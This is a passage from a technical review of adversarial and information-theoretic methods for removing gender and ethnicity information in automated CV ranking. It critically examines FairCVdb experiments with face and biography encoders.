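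Running a second estimator of the same type doesn't solve the problem. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) makes this point about neural estimates of mutual information, comparing them to privacy audits, in which the failure of a weak attack never proves that the privacy loss is small. Failures by many different attacks are some evidence of removal, but they don't set an upper bound on the information that remains. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) tried to derive such a bound from an adversary and found that the adversary's estimate becomes a true upper bound only as the adversary approaches its global optimum.

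### Bounds that point the right way

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, did without the adversary. Because the encoder computes the representation from the input alone, the information it carries about gender can be rewritten as

I(gender; representation) = I(input; representation) − I(input; representation | gender).

The method adds a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild the input from the representation and the candidate's gender. Training compresses the representation while keeping the decoder accurate. Because the decoder already receives gender, any gender information in the representation is redundant, and compression tends to remove it. A weak decoder makes the estimate of gender information too high, which is safer than making it too low.

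The bound includes a constant, the uncertainty that remains in the inputs once gender is known. This constant doesn't affect training, but nobody knows its value for photographs and biographies, so a developer can lower the bound without knowing how high it still is. In Moyer and colleagues' test on census data, new classifiers identified gender with 77.6% accuracy after their method and 88.8% after their reimplementation of Xie and colleagues' adversarial method. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 67.5% of the time, so both representations still contained information about gender.

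Rebuilding a photograph is also difficult. Gupta and colleagues avoid it with a contrastive estimate, which only requires a network to match a representation to the right input among several. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on detecting glaucoma from images and text, uses an upper-bound estimator called CLUB. CLUB relies on a learned model of how one variable depends on the other, so an inaccurate model weakens its guarantee. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) argues that some published bounds of this type do not hold as estimated.

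*FairSplit* (2026) proves an upper bound on a smoothed version of the selection gap between groups. The bound depends on the number of dimensions that the model's final layer may use and on a kernel-based measure of how strongly those dimensions depend on the protected attribute. A developer can compute every term after training. The theorem applies to the model's own linear output layer, but not to a different classifier later trained on the same representation.

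### What equal selection costs in accuracy

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit on accuracy that applies even when removal is perfect. If a model that classifies people as qualified or unqualified selects equal shares of two groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members labeled qualified.

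Suppose the labels record 40% of men and 20% of women as qualified, and the model selects the same share s of each group. If s is 30%, the model must wrongly reject at least 10% of the men and wrongly select at least 10% of the women. In general, the error rate is at least |0.4 − s| for men and |s − 0.2| for women. These lower bounds add up to 0.2 if s is between 0.2 and 0.4, and to more otherwise.

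| Share selected from each group | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error rate, men | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Lowest possible error rate, women | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Sum of the two | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Overall error, 50 men and 50 women | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Overall error, 80 men and 20 women | 16% | 10% | 4% | 14% |

In the pool of 80 men and 20 women, selecting 40% of each group is most accurate, but all the unavoidable errors then fall on the women. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can stay small in this way even when a minority group's error is large.

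If the two groups' selection rates are only approximately equal, the minimum sum of their error rates falls by the size of the remaining gap. A model that selects 40% of the men and 32% of the women just meets the four-fifths benchmark, and its error rates must add up to at least 12 points. The argument also works for numerical scores, with average scores replacing base rates and average absolute errors replacing error rates. In the earlier worked example, past scores averaged one point higher for men than for women. A model with no gender information errs by half a point for every candidate in that example, so the two groups' average errors add up to exactly one point.

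The bound is a minimum and does not predict how much accuracy a given model will lose. In the census data that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000, so the error rates of a model that selects both groups equally must sum to at least 19.7 points. Their ordinary network's error rates already summed to 27.5 points, so the bound alone did not require any increase in error. With an adversarial weight of 5, the selection gap fell from 18.9 points to 3.2 and the summed error rose to 29.5. With a weight of 50, the gap fell only to 2.8 and the summed error rose to 36.0, so the last 0.4-point reduction in the gap added more than three times as much error as the first 15.7 points.

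Zhao and Gordon also proved that identical representations bring the two groups' error rates close together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. On the census data, though, the difference in error rates fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 points at the highest weight. Biased hiring scores violate the condition on decision rules because they differ between men and women of equal merit.

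### When the lost accuracy matters

If merit is equally distributed and the scores are unbiased, the base rates are equal and the bound is zero. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) describes the two extremes. If the label is independent of the protected attribute, a representation can keep all information about the label and reveal none about the attribute. If the two coincide, removing information about one removes it about the other. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016) shows that a classifier can be both as accurate as possible and independent of an unwanted variable in some problems, but not in others.

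Removing gender information can reduce accuracy even when the bound is zero, because the features may mix merit and gender so that the encoder can't separate them without being given gender, as in Zhang and colleagues' toy example.

Biased scores make the base rates differ even when merit does not. Suppose that past raters named 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women as top candidates. Their judgments may have been sound, or there may have been 15 top candidates in each group and the raters replaced five of the women with five weaker men. The table compares a model that reproduces the raters' list with the best model that shortlists 15 men and 15 women.

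| | Agreement with past scores | Accuracy on merit if raters were sound | Accuracy on merit if raters were biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the raters' list | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Selects 15 men and 15 women | 90% | 90% | 100% |

A developer who has only the past scores sees only the first column, where equal selection lowers accuracy by ten percentage points whether the raters were sound or biased. A reported trade-off between fairness and accuracy therefore has no clear meaning unless we know why the scores differ between groups. In real data, the difference may come partly from bias and partly from other causes, such as unequal access to training, in which case only part of the measured loss in accuracy is real.

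The bound can also be used to check published results. With these recorded base rates and a balanced pool, a model that selects equal shares of each group can agree with past scores for at most 90% of candidates. If a reported figure is higher, either the model did not select equal shares or accuracy was measured against different labels.

### Two clean inputs can reveal gender together

A guarantee about one representation does not extend to a combination of several. This matters for models that remove gender and ethnicity information from the face and text representations separately before fusing them. Suppose a candidate pool contains equal numbers of older men, younger men, older women and younger women, and each encoder outputs a single digit.

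| | Face representation | Text representation |
|---|---|---|
| Older men | 1 | 1 |
| Younger men | 0 | 0 |
| Older women | 1 | 0 |
| Younger women | 0 | 1 |

The face representation records only age. It is 1 for half the men and half the women, so even a perfect adversary would be right only 50% of the time. The same is true of the text representation. But anyone who has both can identify every candidate's gender, because the digits match for men and differ for women. Logicians call this pattern an exclusive-or. In terms of information,

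I(gender; face and text) = I(gender; face) + I(gender; text | face) = 0 + 1 bit.

An adversary on the text branch limits I(gender; text) but not I(gender; text | face), the information about gender that the text adds once the face is known. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern synergy.

Training on biased scores could encourage such a code. The score head comes after fusion, so it could reproduce the bias by comparing the digits, and adversaries on the separate branches would not penalise it. The text encoder would need to infer age and gender from the biography, and the face encoder would need to infer age from the photograph. Both are realistic. An exact exclusive-or is unlikely, but a partial one would still cause harm. If the text digit followed the table for 80% of each group and was reversed for the rest, comparing the digits would identify gender 80% of the time, while each branch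 adversary would still be right only 50% of the time.

An adversary placed after fusion helps only if it is flexible enough. Logistic regression, a common choice of probe, would give every candidate in this example a 50% probability of being a woman, because neither digit is informative by itself. A network with a hidden layer can learn to compare the two digits.

### Can a representation contain merit and nothing else?

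Least-privilege learning aims to train representations that are useful for one task and reveal nothing else. The name comes from the security rule that a computer program should have only the access it needs. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) formally defines this goal and proves that it usually cannot be achieved.

Their definition allows for what the label itself reveals, which they call fundamental leakage. With the past scores above, someone who knew only which candidates the raters had named could guess "man" for those and "woman" for the rest and be right 60% of the time. Any model that predicts these scores accurately has to reveal that much, so Stadler and colleagues asked whether a representation can avoid revealing anything more.

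They proved that a useful representation can't avoid revealing something beyond the label if the label is always somewhat uncertain given the input. This is a reasonable assumption about human ratings, since two raters may disagree about the same CV. Suppose that guesses of the label are right 50% of the time without the representation and 80% of the time with it, a factor of 1.6. Then an observer who already knows the label can predict some other attribute better by at least the same factor after seeing the representation. The result holds for every training method. The main exception is a label that is a fixed function of the input, because the representation can then consist of the label alone.

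The theorem rules out the claim that a representation contains only information about merit, but it does not identify the attribute that leaks. That attribute could be age, or a combination of features that no employer would care about. Removing gender information therefore remains possible, and Stadler and colleagues found that gradient reversal reduced leakage of the attribute they targeted.

Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They used 13,143 photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling" and "attractive", trained networks to predict one label at a time, and measured how well other attributes could be inferred. For each network, they then used gradient reversal to remove the attribute that leaked most. Leakage of another attribute increased, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. In every case, at least one attribute leaked by a larger factor than the representation's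 gain on its own task. An employer who removes gender from a face representation should therefore check again for ethnicity and age, even if earlier tests found little of either.

### The price of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that when a protected attribute is removed completely, the amount of original information that can survive is at most H(input | attribute), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose there are four equally common profiles: a strong man, a weak man, a strong woman and a weak woman. Identifying a profile takes two bits, or one bit if gender is known, so perfect erasure must lose at least one bit. It loses exactly one if the two strong profiles share one code and the two weak profiles share another.

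That bound applies to information in general and does not guarantee that information about merit is kept. Pairing the strong man with either the strong woman or the weak woman keeps one bit, but only the first pairing preserves the difference in merit. The second makes the codes useless for ranking. In adversarial training, the encoder has to learn the right pairing from the score loss.

A one-to-one pairing is possible only if the two groups' profiles have matching frequencies. Suppose half the men but only 20% of the women have strong profiles. To give both groups the men's mix of codes, an encoder would have to assign the "strong" code to three in eight of the women with weak profiles. The paper's method for unequal groups makes such assignments at random, so two women with identical CVs could receive different representations, which an employer would struggle to justify to the woman who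 lost out.

The paper's assumptions are also far from ordinary hiring data. It assumes a finite set of possible inputs with known frequencies, and that no input occurs in more than one group, so the original data identify gender perfectly. Real CVs overlap between men and women, and the method has to estimate the frequencies from a sample. According to the paper, this estimation may explain a slight loss of useful information in its tests on real word embeddings.

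### Where hiring data depart from the theorems

Most of these results apply to whole populations, but an employer has data on only a limited number of past applicants. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee small disparities between groups for every possible data distribution, even when a perfect solution exists, because chance differences between samples can create disparities. Small groups are the most exposed to these chance differences. This is a worst-case result, and disparities may be smaller on typical data.

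Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) address sampling error directly in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. Their method sets aside some data before training the encoder. It then trains a separate adversary on the finished representation, measures that adversary's performance on the reserved data, and calculates a confidence limit for the largest selection gap any classifier could produce. If the limit exceeds the user's threshold, the method returns no model. In tests on three datasets, it kept the gap below the threshold in at least the intended 90% of runs. Several rival methods, including Madras and colleagues' adversarial method, met the threshold on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

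A guarantee like this requires many applicants. If the separate adversary does no better than chance on 1,000 reserved applicants, half of them women, a 90% confidence interval still allows a selection gap of up to about 5 percentage points. With 100 applicants, it allows a gap of up to about 16 points. If only 50 of the 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority, the limit for that group is about 12 points. These figures reflect the uncertainty from limited data, but they assume that the separate adversary is optimal and so don't account for a weak one.

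Luo and colleagues also assume that future candidates come from the same distribution as past ones. A new job advertisement, a different office location or a change in how people write CVs can break this assumption, and representations that had the same distribution for last year's men and women may have different distributions for this year's. Disclosing gender or ethnicity is also often voluntary, so the candidates who disclose it may be unrepresentative. An adversary trained only on them may miss cues that are common among the rest.

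Equal merit among applicants is also an assumption, even if the wider population has no group differences, because people choose whether to apply. If women tend to apply only when they meet every requirement and men apply more freely, the women in the pool will be better qualified on average. Selecting equal shares of the women and men would then reject some women in favour of weaker men, even with unbiased scores.

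## Synthetic CVs with photographs

Researchers who create synthetic applicants can decide how merit is distributed among them and how far the training scores deviate from merit. A group at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid built FairCVdb for this purpose and published experiments on its photographs in 2020 and 2023.

### 24,000 invented applicants

In *Bias in Multimodal AI*, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020) gave each of 24,000 profiles a gender, one of three ethnic labels, a real photograph and 12 numbers describing qualifications. The numbers cover education, experience, availability, a recommendation letter and proficiency in eight languages. Education levels follow US census figures, with no distinction by gender or ethnicity.

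The photographs come from DiveFace, which Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) compiled in *SensitiveNets* from Flickr pictures of 24,000 people. It has 4,000 people in each of six groups, defined by gender and three broad regions of ancestry. The first region is East Asia, the second combines sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and the third combines Europe, North America and Latin America. Morales and colleagues drew the boundaries to make the groups as different as possible, which also makes the labels easy for a classifier to predict. Because the second region is so broad, a model could treat the three ancestry groups equally and still treat Nigerian and Indian candidates differently.

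Each candidate's merit score is a weighted sum of the 12 numbers plus a little random noise:

score = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₁₂x₁₂ + β.

Peña and colleagues set the weights α by hand after consulting a recruitment expert. Two candidates with identical CVs can receive slightly different scores because of the noise β. The formula does not use gender, ethnicity or the photograph. The biased scores penalise one group. The 2023 version has one set of scores that penalises women and another that penalises one ethnic group and raises the scores of a second. The models train on 19,200 profiles and rank the remaining 4,800.

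### SensitiveNets

Peña and colleagues used SensitiveNets, which Morales and colleagues had developed in the same laboratory, to remove gender and ethnicity information from the photographs. The method keeps the weights of a trained face-recognition network fixed and adds layers that convert its output into a representation intended to exclude this information.

Two losses train these layers. The triplet loss keeps people recognisable. Each training example consists of two photographs of one person and one of somebody else, and the loss falls as the matching pair moves closer together and the third photograph moves away. The other loss is a penalty based on an attribute detector, a classifier that learns to predict gender or ethnicity from the cleaned representation. For each photograph, the penalty is

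Λ = log(1 + |0.9 − P|),

where P is the probability that the detector assigns to one fixed class, such as "male", whatever the person's actual gender.

The target is therefore 0.9 for every face. If the detector outputs a 90% probability of "male" for all men and women, its output does not distinguish them. Morales and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.9. The value does not depend on the number of classes, because *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2020) uses it to remove facial expressions, with "neutral" as the fixed class among six.

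The table shows the penalty for different detector outputs, and how strongly it pushes the detector's log-odds of "male" up or down.

| Detector's probability of "male" | Penalty | Push on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | +0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | +0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.009 |

Most of the penalty initially comes from women's faces, so training mainly changes their representations until the detector classifies them as male. But the penalty changes a representation very little when the detector is nearly certain that the face is a woman's. Gradient reversal has the same weakness.

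The target of 0.9 also creates a problem that the paper does not discuss. Against a fully adapted detector, the penalty can be lower for a representation that leaks gender than for one that does not. Suppose the pool has equal numbers of men and women. If the representation contains no gender information, a retrained detector would output 0.5 for every face, for a penalty of 0.34. If the representation instead sorts faces into two equal clusters, one 90% male and the other 10% male, the retrained detector would output 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, for an average penalty of only 0.29. SensitiveNets can therefore remove gender only because the layers train against a detector that stays fixed between retraining rounds. A target of 0.5 would avoid the problem, since the penalty would be zero for the representation without gender information and positive for the clustered one.

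Morales and colleagues nevertheless found a large effect when they trained new classifiers on the cleaned faces. Accuracy in predicting gender fell from 95–98% to 55–59%, where chance is 50%. For ethnicity it fell from 97–99% to 54–55%, where chance is 33%. Removing gender information reduced accuracy in face verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person) only slightly, from 98.4% to 96.8%. On CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity photographs, new classifiers still identified gender correctly 65–67% of the time.

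In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) independently reimplemented the method, with much less success. They had to work from the published description and train on different photographs. New classifiers could still identify gender with 94.8% accuracy after removal, compared with 96.0% without it.

### The 2020 shortlists

Peña and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of ten units each, to predict the scores from the 12 qualifications and various other inputs. They shortlisted the 100 highest-scoring candidates out of 4,800. The ethnic gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the largest and smallest shares of the shortlist held by any ethnic group. The ethnicity figures come from models trained on ethnicity-biased scores.

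| Input added to the qualifications | Training scores | Men in the top 100 | Largest ethnic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and ethnicity labels | Merit | 51% | 1 |
| Gender and ethnicity labels | Biased | 87% | 89 |
| Ordinary face representation | Biased | 77% | 37 |
| Cleaned face representation | Biased | 50% | 5 |
| Nothing | Biased | 50% | 2 |

The photograph was enough to reproduce much of the bias. With an ordinary face representation, the selection ratio between women and men was 0.30, far below the four-fifths benchmark. The bias was smaller than with explicit labels, perhaps because the model received only 20 numbers per face and had to learn from them which faces belonged to women.

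With the cleaned face representation, the selection ratio between women and men rose to 1, and the lowest ratio between any two ethnic groups rose from 0.30 to 0.86. Only the face representation changed between these models, so the improvement must come from the cleaning.

However, the shortlists are too short to compare small gaps reliably. If an employer drew 100 names at random from this pool, the largest ethnic gap would average about 10 points. The gaps of 5 points with cleaned faces and 2 points without photographs are therefore both compatible with no ethnic bias. The original gap of 37 points is far too large to be chance.

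### A photograph with no merit in it

As the last row of the table shows, leaving out the photograph also produced a 50/50 shortlist, with no detector, penalty or extra training. The merit formula ignores the face, so the model lost no useful information. This limits what the experiment can show about adversarial removal, since an employer with these data should simply delete the photographs.

The same feature of the data makes it impossible to measure how much information about merit is lost in removal. Adversarial training is useful when an input contains information about both merit and a protected attribute, and the encoder has to keep the former while discarding the latter. In the 2020 data, a method that replaced every face representation with random numbers would also have produced a balanced shortlist. Morales and colleagues' verification results are some evidence that SensitiveNets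 is more selective, but recognising a person is a different task from judging a candidate.

A balanced shortlist is not necessarily a good one, since drawing lots would also select men and women in about equal numbers. Because the data are synthetic, Peña and colleagues could have identified the 100 candidates with the highest merit scores and counted how many reached each shortlist. Neither the 2020 paper nor its 2023 successor reports this count. The cleaned model should do better than the biased one on merit in this setting, but the published results do not show by how much.

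It is also unclear whether the removal penalty and the score loss were optimized together. The 2020 paper gives the training objective as the score loss plus the SensitiveNets penalty. But the 2023 dataset includes the cleaned face representation as a ready-made input in each profile, which suggests that the researchers cleaned the faces before training the ranking model. In that case, the score loss could not have affected the cleaning. The penalty also has no adjustable weight corresponding to λ, so the experiments cover only one level of removal and don't give a curve of fairness against accuracy.

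### Adding biographies

The 2023 version of FairCVdb made the task more realistic by adding a name, an occupation and a biography to each profile. Peña and colleagues took the biographies from Common Crawl Bios, a collection of real online biographies labelled by gender and occupation. They left out the first sentence of each biography, which usually gives the person's name and occupation. They also reduced the languages from eight to three, leaving seven qualifications.

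In this version, the biography does contain information about merit. Peña and colleagues grouped ten occupations into four sectors, such as health care and education, and gave each sector a "suitability" value between 0.25 and 1 for the imagined job, which forms part of the merit score. The ranking model does not receive this value directly, so it has to infer the sector from the biography. Each sector has equal numbers of men and women, so suitability does not favour either gender.

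The researchers compared the merit-trained and bias-trained models described earlier with a third, which was trained on biased scores like the second but used scrubbed biographies and faces cleaned by SensitiveNets. The shortlist was the top 1,000 candidates. The leakage figures come from a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, trained on the representation just after fusion.

| | Merit scores | Biased scores | Biased scores, scrubbed text and cleaned faces |
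|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio, gender | 93% | 37% | 89% |
| Lowest selection ratio between ethnic groups | 88% | 37% | 83% |
| Gender probe (chance is 50%) | 65.0% | 89.5% | 54.1% |
| Ethnicity probe (chance is 33%) | 54.1% | 76.4% | 48.9% |

The third model satisfies the four-fifths benchmark for both attributes, and this probe recovers little gender information from its fused representation. A random forest and a neural network did no better on gender, scoring 51.9% and 52.9%. The paper describes the third model as even more balanced between men and women than the merit-trained one, but the merit-trained model is more balanced according to the paper's own figures.

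The paper reports 54.13% and 51.94% for the first two gender probes on the third model, and the same two figures for the ethnicity probes on the merit-trained model. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

A more serious limitation is that the third model uses both scrubbed biographies and cleaned faces, while the second uses neither. Either change alone would probably have left a good deal of bias, because the model could still have inferred gender from the other input. But the paper reports no model with only one of the changes, and none with scrubbed biographies and no photograph. The adversary's share of the improvement from 37% to 89% is therefore unknown. Given the 2020 results, deleting the photograph might have worked as well as cleaning it.

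Peña and colleagues also avoided the hardest part of the problem by using the adversarial method only on the face, which had no bearing on merit. The biography mixed merit with gender, and they handled it by scrubbing. Later experiments on the same data leave out the photograph and apply adversarial training to the biographies.

### Where the remaining ethnicity signal came from

Ethnicity was harder to remove than gender. The three probes still identified a candidate's ethnic group 48–50% of the time after scrubbing and cleaning, well above the chance level of 33%. The average KL divergence between the ethnic groups' scores fell from 0.178 to 0.061, still above the merit-trained model's 0.023.

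Peña and colleagues attribute this to the structured CV fields, which they call a "soft proxy". If they are right, even a perfectly cleaned photograph would have left the signal in place.

But the evidence for this explanation is weak, and some of it suggests that the face is the source. Morales and colleagues found 54–55% accuracy on cleaned faces, which is higher than the 48–50% found after fusion, so the faces alone could explain the accuracy after fusion. The biographies are an unlikely source, because Peña and colleagues matched them to profiles by gender, not by ethnicity.

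The 2020 experiments also included a model trained on ethnicity-biased scores with the qualifications but no photograph as input. If the qualifications had been a strong proxy for ethnicity, that model should have reproduced the bias, but its largest ethnic gap was 2 points. A weak proxy could have gone unnoticed in a shortlist of 100, and the 2023 qualifications were a different set. Still, the researchers describe the merit scores as equally distributed across ethnic groups, which would be surprising if the qualifications that determine them differed much between groups. A probe trained on the seven qualifications alone would show whether they are a proxy for ethnicity, and the dataset is public.

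Whatever its source, the remaining signal seems to have slightly affected who was shortlisted. The third model's largest ethnic gap was 6.1 points, and a random shortlist of 1,000 would have a gap that large only about one time in 50. The merit-trained model had a gap of 4.2 points, which would occur by chance about one time in six. Compared with that model, the third gave 2.5 points more of the shortlist to the group that had the largest share under biased scores, and the smallest group's share hardly changed.

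A shorter list would probably have made the disparity look worse. The ratio of 83% applies when about one candidate in five is shortlisted. If the groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same difference between their averages would give a ratio of about 73% for a shortlist of 100. That ratio would fail the four-fifths test.

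## Synthetic CVs with biographies

The biographies in FairCVdb are a harder test of adversarial removal than the photographs, because they reveal the candidate's job sector, which counts towards merit, as well as gender. A good method has to remove the gender information while keeping the job sector. Research groups in Madrid and Brussels have each tried to do this with adversarial training and by editing the text.

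### An adversary on the text

In their 2025 experiments, Peña and colleagues used only the biographies and the seven CV fields. They compared the language models BERT and RoBERTa as frozen text encoders. The adversary acted on the 300-number text representation, using the "learning not to learn" loss with λ set to 0.1. Each ranking model then shortlisted 500 of the 4,800 test candidates.

The table shows the results for BERT. The best candidates are the 500 with the highest merit scores, and the recall figures imply that these were 250 men and 250 women.

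| Training | Selection ratio | KL divergence | Best men found | Best women found | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit scores | 0.95 | 0.008 | 192 | 199 | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 0.44 | 0.310 | 219 | 137 | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, adversary | 0.85 | 0.042 | 216 | 199 | 83.0% |
| Biased scores, masked words | 0.97 | 0.027 | 186 | 191 | 75.4% |

When trained on biased scores without an adversary, the model missed 35 more of the best candidates than the merit-trained model because it selected weaker men instead. The adversary raised the selection ratio above the four-fifths benchmark and more than made up the lost recall. With RoBERTa, the selection ratio similarly rose from 0.49 to 0.83, and recall rose from 69.8% to 80.0%.

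The adversarial model also beat the merit-trained one, which is odd because the merit-trained model learned from the same kind of scores that define the best 500. A model that learns from biased scores without any information about gender can at best subtract the same amount from everyone, which produces the same ranking as merit. Hiding gender can therefore correct for biased scores, but it should not produce a better ranking than training on merit.

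Peña and colleagues suggest that the adversary encouraged the model to focus on the other features. That could explain the improvement over the biased model, but not the lead over the merit-trained model, which had no reason to use gender.

The lead is probably not just luck, since RoBERTa shows a lead of the same size (80.0% against 75.2%). The adversary may have improved training for reasons unrelated to gender. An extra loss on a hidden layer can act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting quirks of its training data. The merit-trained model may also have needed more than ten passes through the data to perform its best. Attaching the same adversary to a merit-trained model would test this explanation, but Peña and colleagues report neither such a model nor repeated runs from different starting weights.

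All of BERT's lead came from men. The adversarial model found 24 more of the best men than the merit-trained model and the same number of the best women. It also shortlisted 271 men, compared with the merit-trained model's 243. Plausibly, the adversarial model was better at judging merit in both groups, but a leftover preference for men cancelled the gain for women. If so, the biased scores were still keeping some women off the shortlist.

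### Masking the words the model relied on

Peña and colleagues' other method edits the biographies. It uses Integrated Gradients, which moves step by step from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each word along the way. They took the 20 most influential words from each CV and listed the 30 most prominent for each combination of gender and job sector.

The lists included the pronouns that scrubbing usually deletes, but also subtler clues. In the education sector, the women's list included "husband", "children", "psychology" and "health", while the men's list included "technology", "engineering" and "economics". The researchers replaced the identified words and the candidates' names with a blank marker, then retrained the model on the biased scores.

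Masking gave a nearly balanced shortlist, with a selection ratio of 0.97, but its recall was 7.6 percentage points lower than the adversary's. Some of the masked words probably helped the model to recognise a candidate's sector. For example, "engineering" is a clue to both gender and occupation in these biographies.

Peña and colleagues conclude that masking removed the bias more effectively, and by selection ratio it did. However, the adversarial model shortlisted more of the best women than the masked model (199 against 191), even though it shortlisted fewer women overall (229 against 246). A highly qualified woman would therefore have had a slightly better chance with the adversarial model. Masking has the practical advantage that an auditor can read the list of masked words and object to it.

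### What scrubbing leaves behind

Before training any adversary, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys measured how much gender information the biographies contain. They compared nine pre-trained text encoders, from the older word-vector collections fastText and GloVe to two commercial models from OpenAI. For each encoder, they trained a new classifier to predict gender from the biography's embedding and the CV fields. The classifiers were right for 97–99.5% of candidates with the original biographies and 74.5–80% with scrubbed ones. The larger OpenAI model leaked the most in both cases.

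The scrubbed biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (2019), which first collected them. Scrubbing deletes the person's first name and eleven words, such as "she", "his" and "mrs". It leaves "husband", "mother" and "women", which the study identified as likely proxies for gender. The study also found that too many words correlate with gender for it to be feasible to delete them all.

The gender classifiers in *Bias in Bios* were less accurate on scrubbed text, at 65.5% and 68.2%. One likely reason is that they were tested on equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. FairCVdb balances men and women within each of its four sectors, but apparently not within each occupation. Its health-care sector combines nurses, physicians and surgeons, and only 14.6% of the surgeons in the *Bias in Bios* test data are women. A classifier that can tell a surgeon's biography from a nurse's can therefore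 often guess the person's gender.

FairCVdb is easier than real hiring because its merit scores depend on the sector and not on the occupation. A model can therefore discard the difference between nurses and surgeons without losing accuracy, but a hospital hiring a surgeon needs that information.

### Translating a biography into French and back

Scrubbing does not change a person's writing style, which can also reveal gender. In the bachelor's thesis *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, Petkova (2025) tried to remove both explicit and stylistic clues. Petkova deleted names, titles and pronouns, replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "mother" with "parent", and then used Google Translate to translate each biography into French and back into English.

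Petkova trained two BERT-based models on biased scores, one with the original biographies and one with the edited ones. With the edited biographies, women's share of the top 100 rose from 23% to 44%, which raised the selection ratio from 0.30 to 0.79, and the KL divergence fell from 0.237 to 0.015. The same approach did not significantly reduce ethnic bias, as expected, because the biographies contain little information about ethnicity.

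The case for translation rests on *Personalized Machine Translation* (Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues, 2016), which found that an author's gender is harder to detect after human or machine translation. But the researchers translated in one direction only, used older, statistical translation software, and studied political speeches and TED talks. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey of ways to disguise who wrote a text, describes round-trip translation as a standard baseline. In one study it covers, human rewriters fooled a classifier more often than round-trip translation did.

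French possessives do not show the owner's gender, so the software has to choose between "his" and "her" when it translates back into English. It could restore a pronoun that scrubbing had removed, and could base its choice on a stereotype about the job.

Petkova did not test scrubbing and translation separately, but the results can be roughly compared with those of Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys' BERT model, which used scrubbed biographies without translation or an adversary. That model shortlisted 42 women out of 100, with a KL divergence of 0.023. Translation may therefore have added very little, although the two models also differed in their scrubbing and network design.

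### Why the error barely moved

Petkova found that the shortlist was much fairer with the edited biographies, but the average error against the merit scores barely changed. It was 0.050 with the original biographies and 0.049 with the edited ones.

The likely explanation is that average error does not reflect this kind of improvement. With the original text, the model scores men about right and marks women down by the full penalty. Without gender information, it marks everyone down by half the penalty. In a balanced pool, the average error is the same in both cases, but only the second preserves the ranking by merit, because it subtracts the same amount from everyone.

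Petkova's figures suggest that the gender penalty in FairCVdb is roughly 0.1. Zhao and Gordon's limit on accuracy implies that a model with no gender information should then miss the biased scores by at least 0.05 on average. This gives a rough test for other experiments on the same data. A model whose average error against the biased scores is well below 0.05 is probably still using gender.

### Choosing λ along a Pareto front

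Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys' searches for λ and the other settings differ only in α, the weight on KL divergence relative to error. The invented results below, for the original biographies, show how the selection among these searches works.

| α | Error against biased scores | KL divergence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.20 | Sets the error limit at 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.12 | Within the limit |
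| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.08 | Chosen |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.02 | Over the limit |
| 1.0 | 0.055 | 0.03 | Worse than α = 0.5 on both measures |

The first four models form the Pareto front. The 30% error limit excludes the α = 0.5 model, and the α = 0.2 model has the lowest KL divergence of the remaining three. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then retrain the chosen model on all the training data and test it once.

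The 30% limit may prevent full removal, because it leaves less room for correcting the biased scores when the biased model reproduces them more accurately. If a model without gender information has an error of about 0.05, it can qualify only if the α = 0 model has an error of at least 0.038. Petkova's model with the original biographies had an error of 0.018, which would have put the limit at 0.023.

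The chosen values of α suggest that the limit had this effect. The searches covered values up to 5, but the values chosen for the adversarial models on original biographies were all between 0.1 and 0.5. A higher α should generally have produced models with lower KL divergence, and the rule would have selected those models unless their errors were too high. The paper reports the chosen α for each model but not the chosen λ, so readers cannot tell how strong the adversaries were.

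### Nine encoders, with and without an adversary

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained every model on biased scores and shortlisted 100 of the 4,800 test candidates. The table gives averages over the nine encoders, calculated from their results.

| Biographies | Adversary | Error against biased scores | KL divergence | Selection ratio | Models at 0.8 or above | Recall | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
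| Original | No | 0.057 | 0.227 | 0.28 | 0 of 9 | 67% | 54 points |
| Original | Yes | 0.039 | 0.092 | 0.55 | 0 of 9 | 76% | 31 points |
| Scrubbed | No | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0.75 | 2 of 9 | 74% | 16 points |
| Scrubbed | Yes | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.76 | 2 of 9 | 78% | 19 points |

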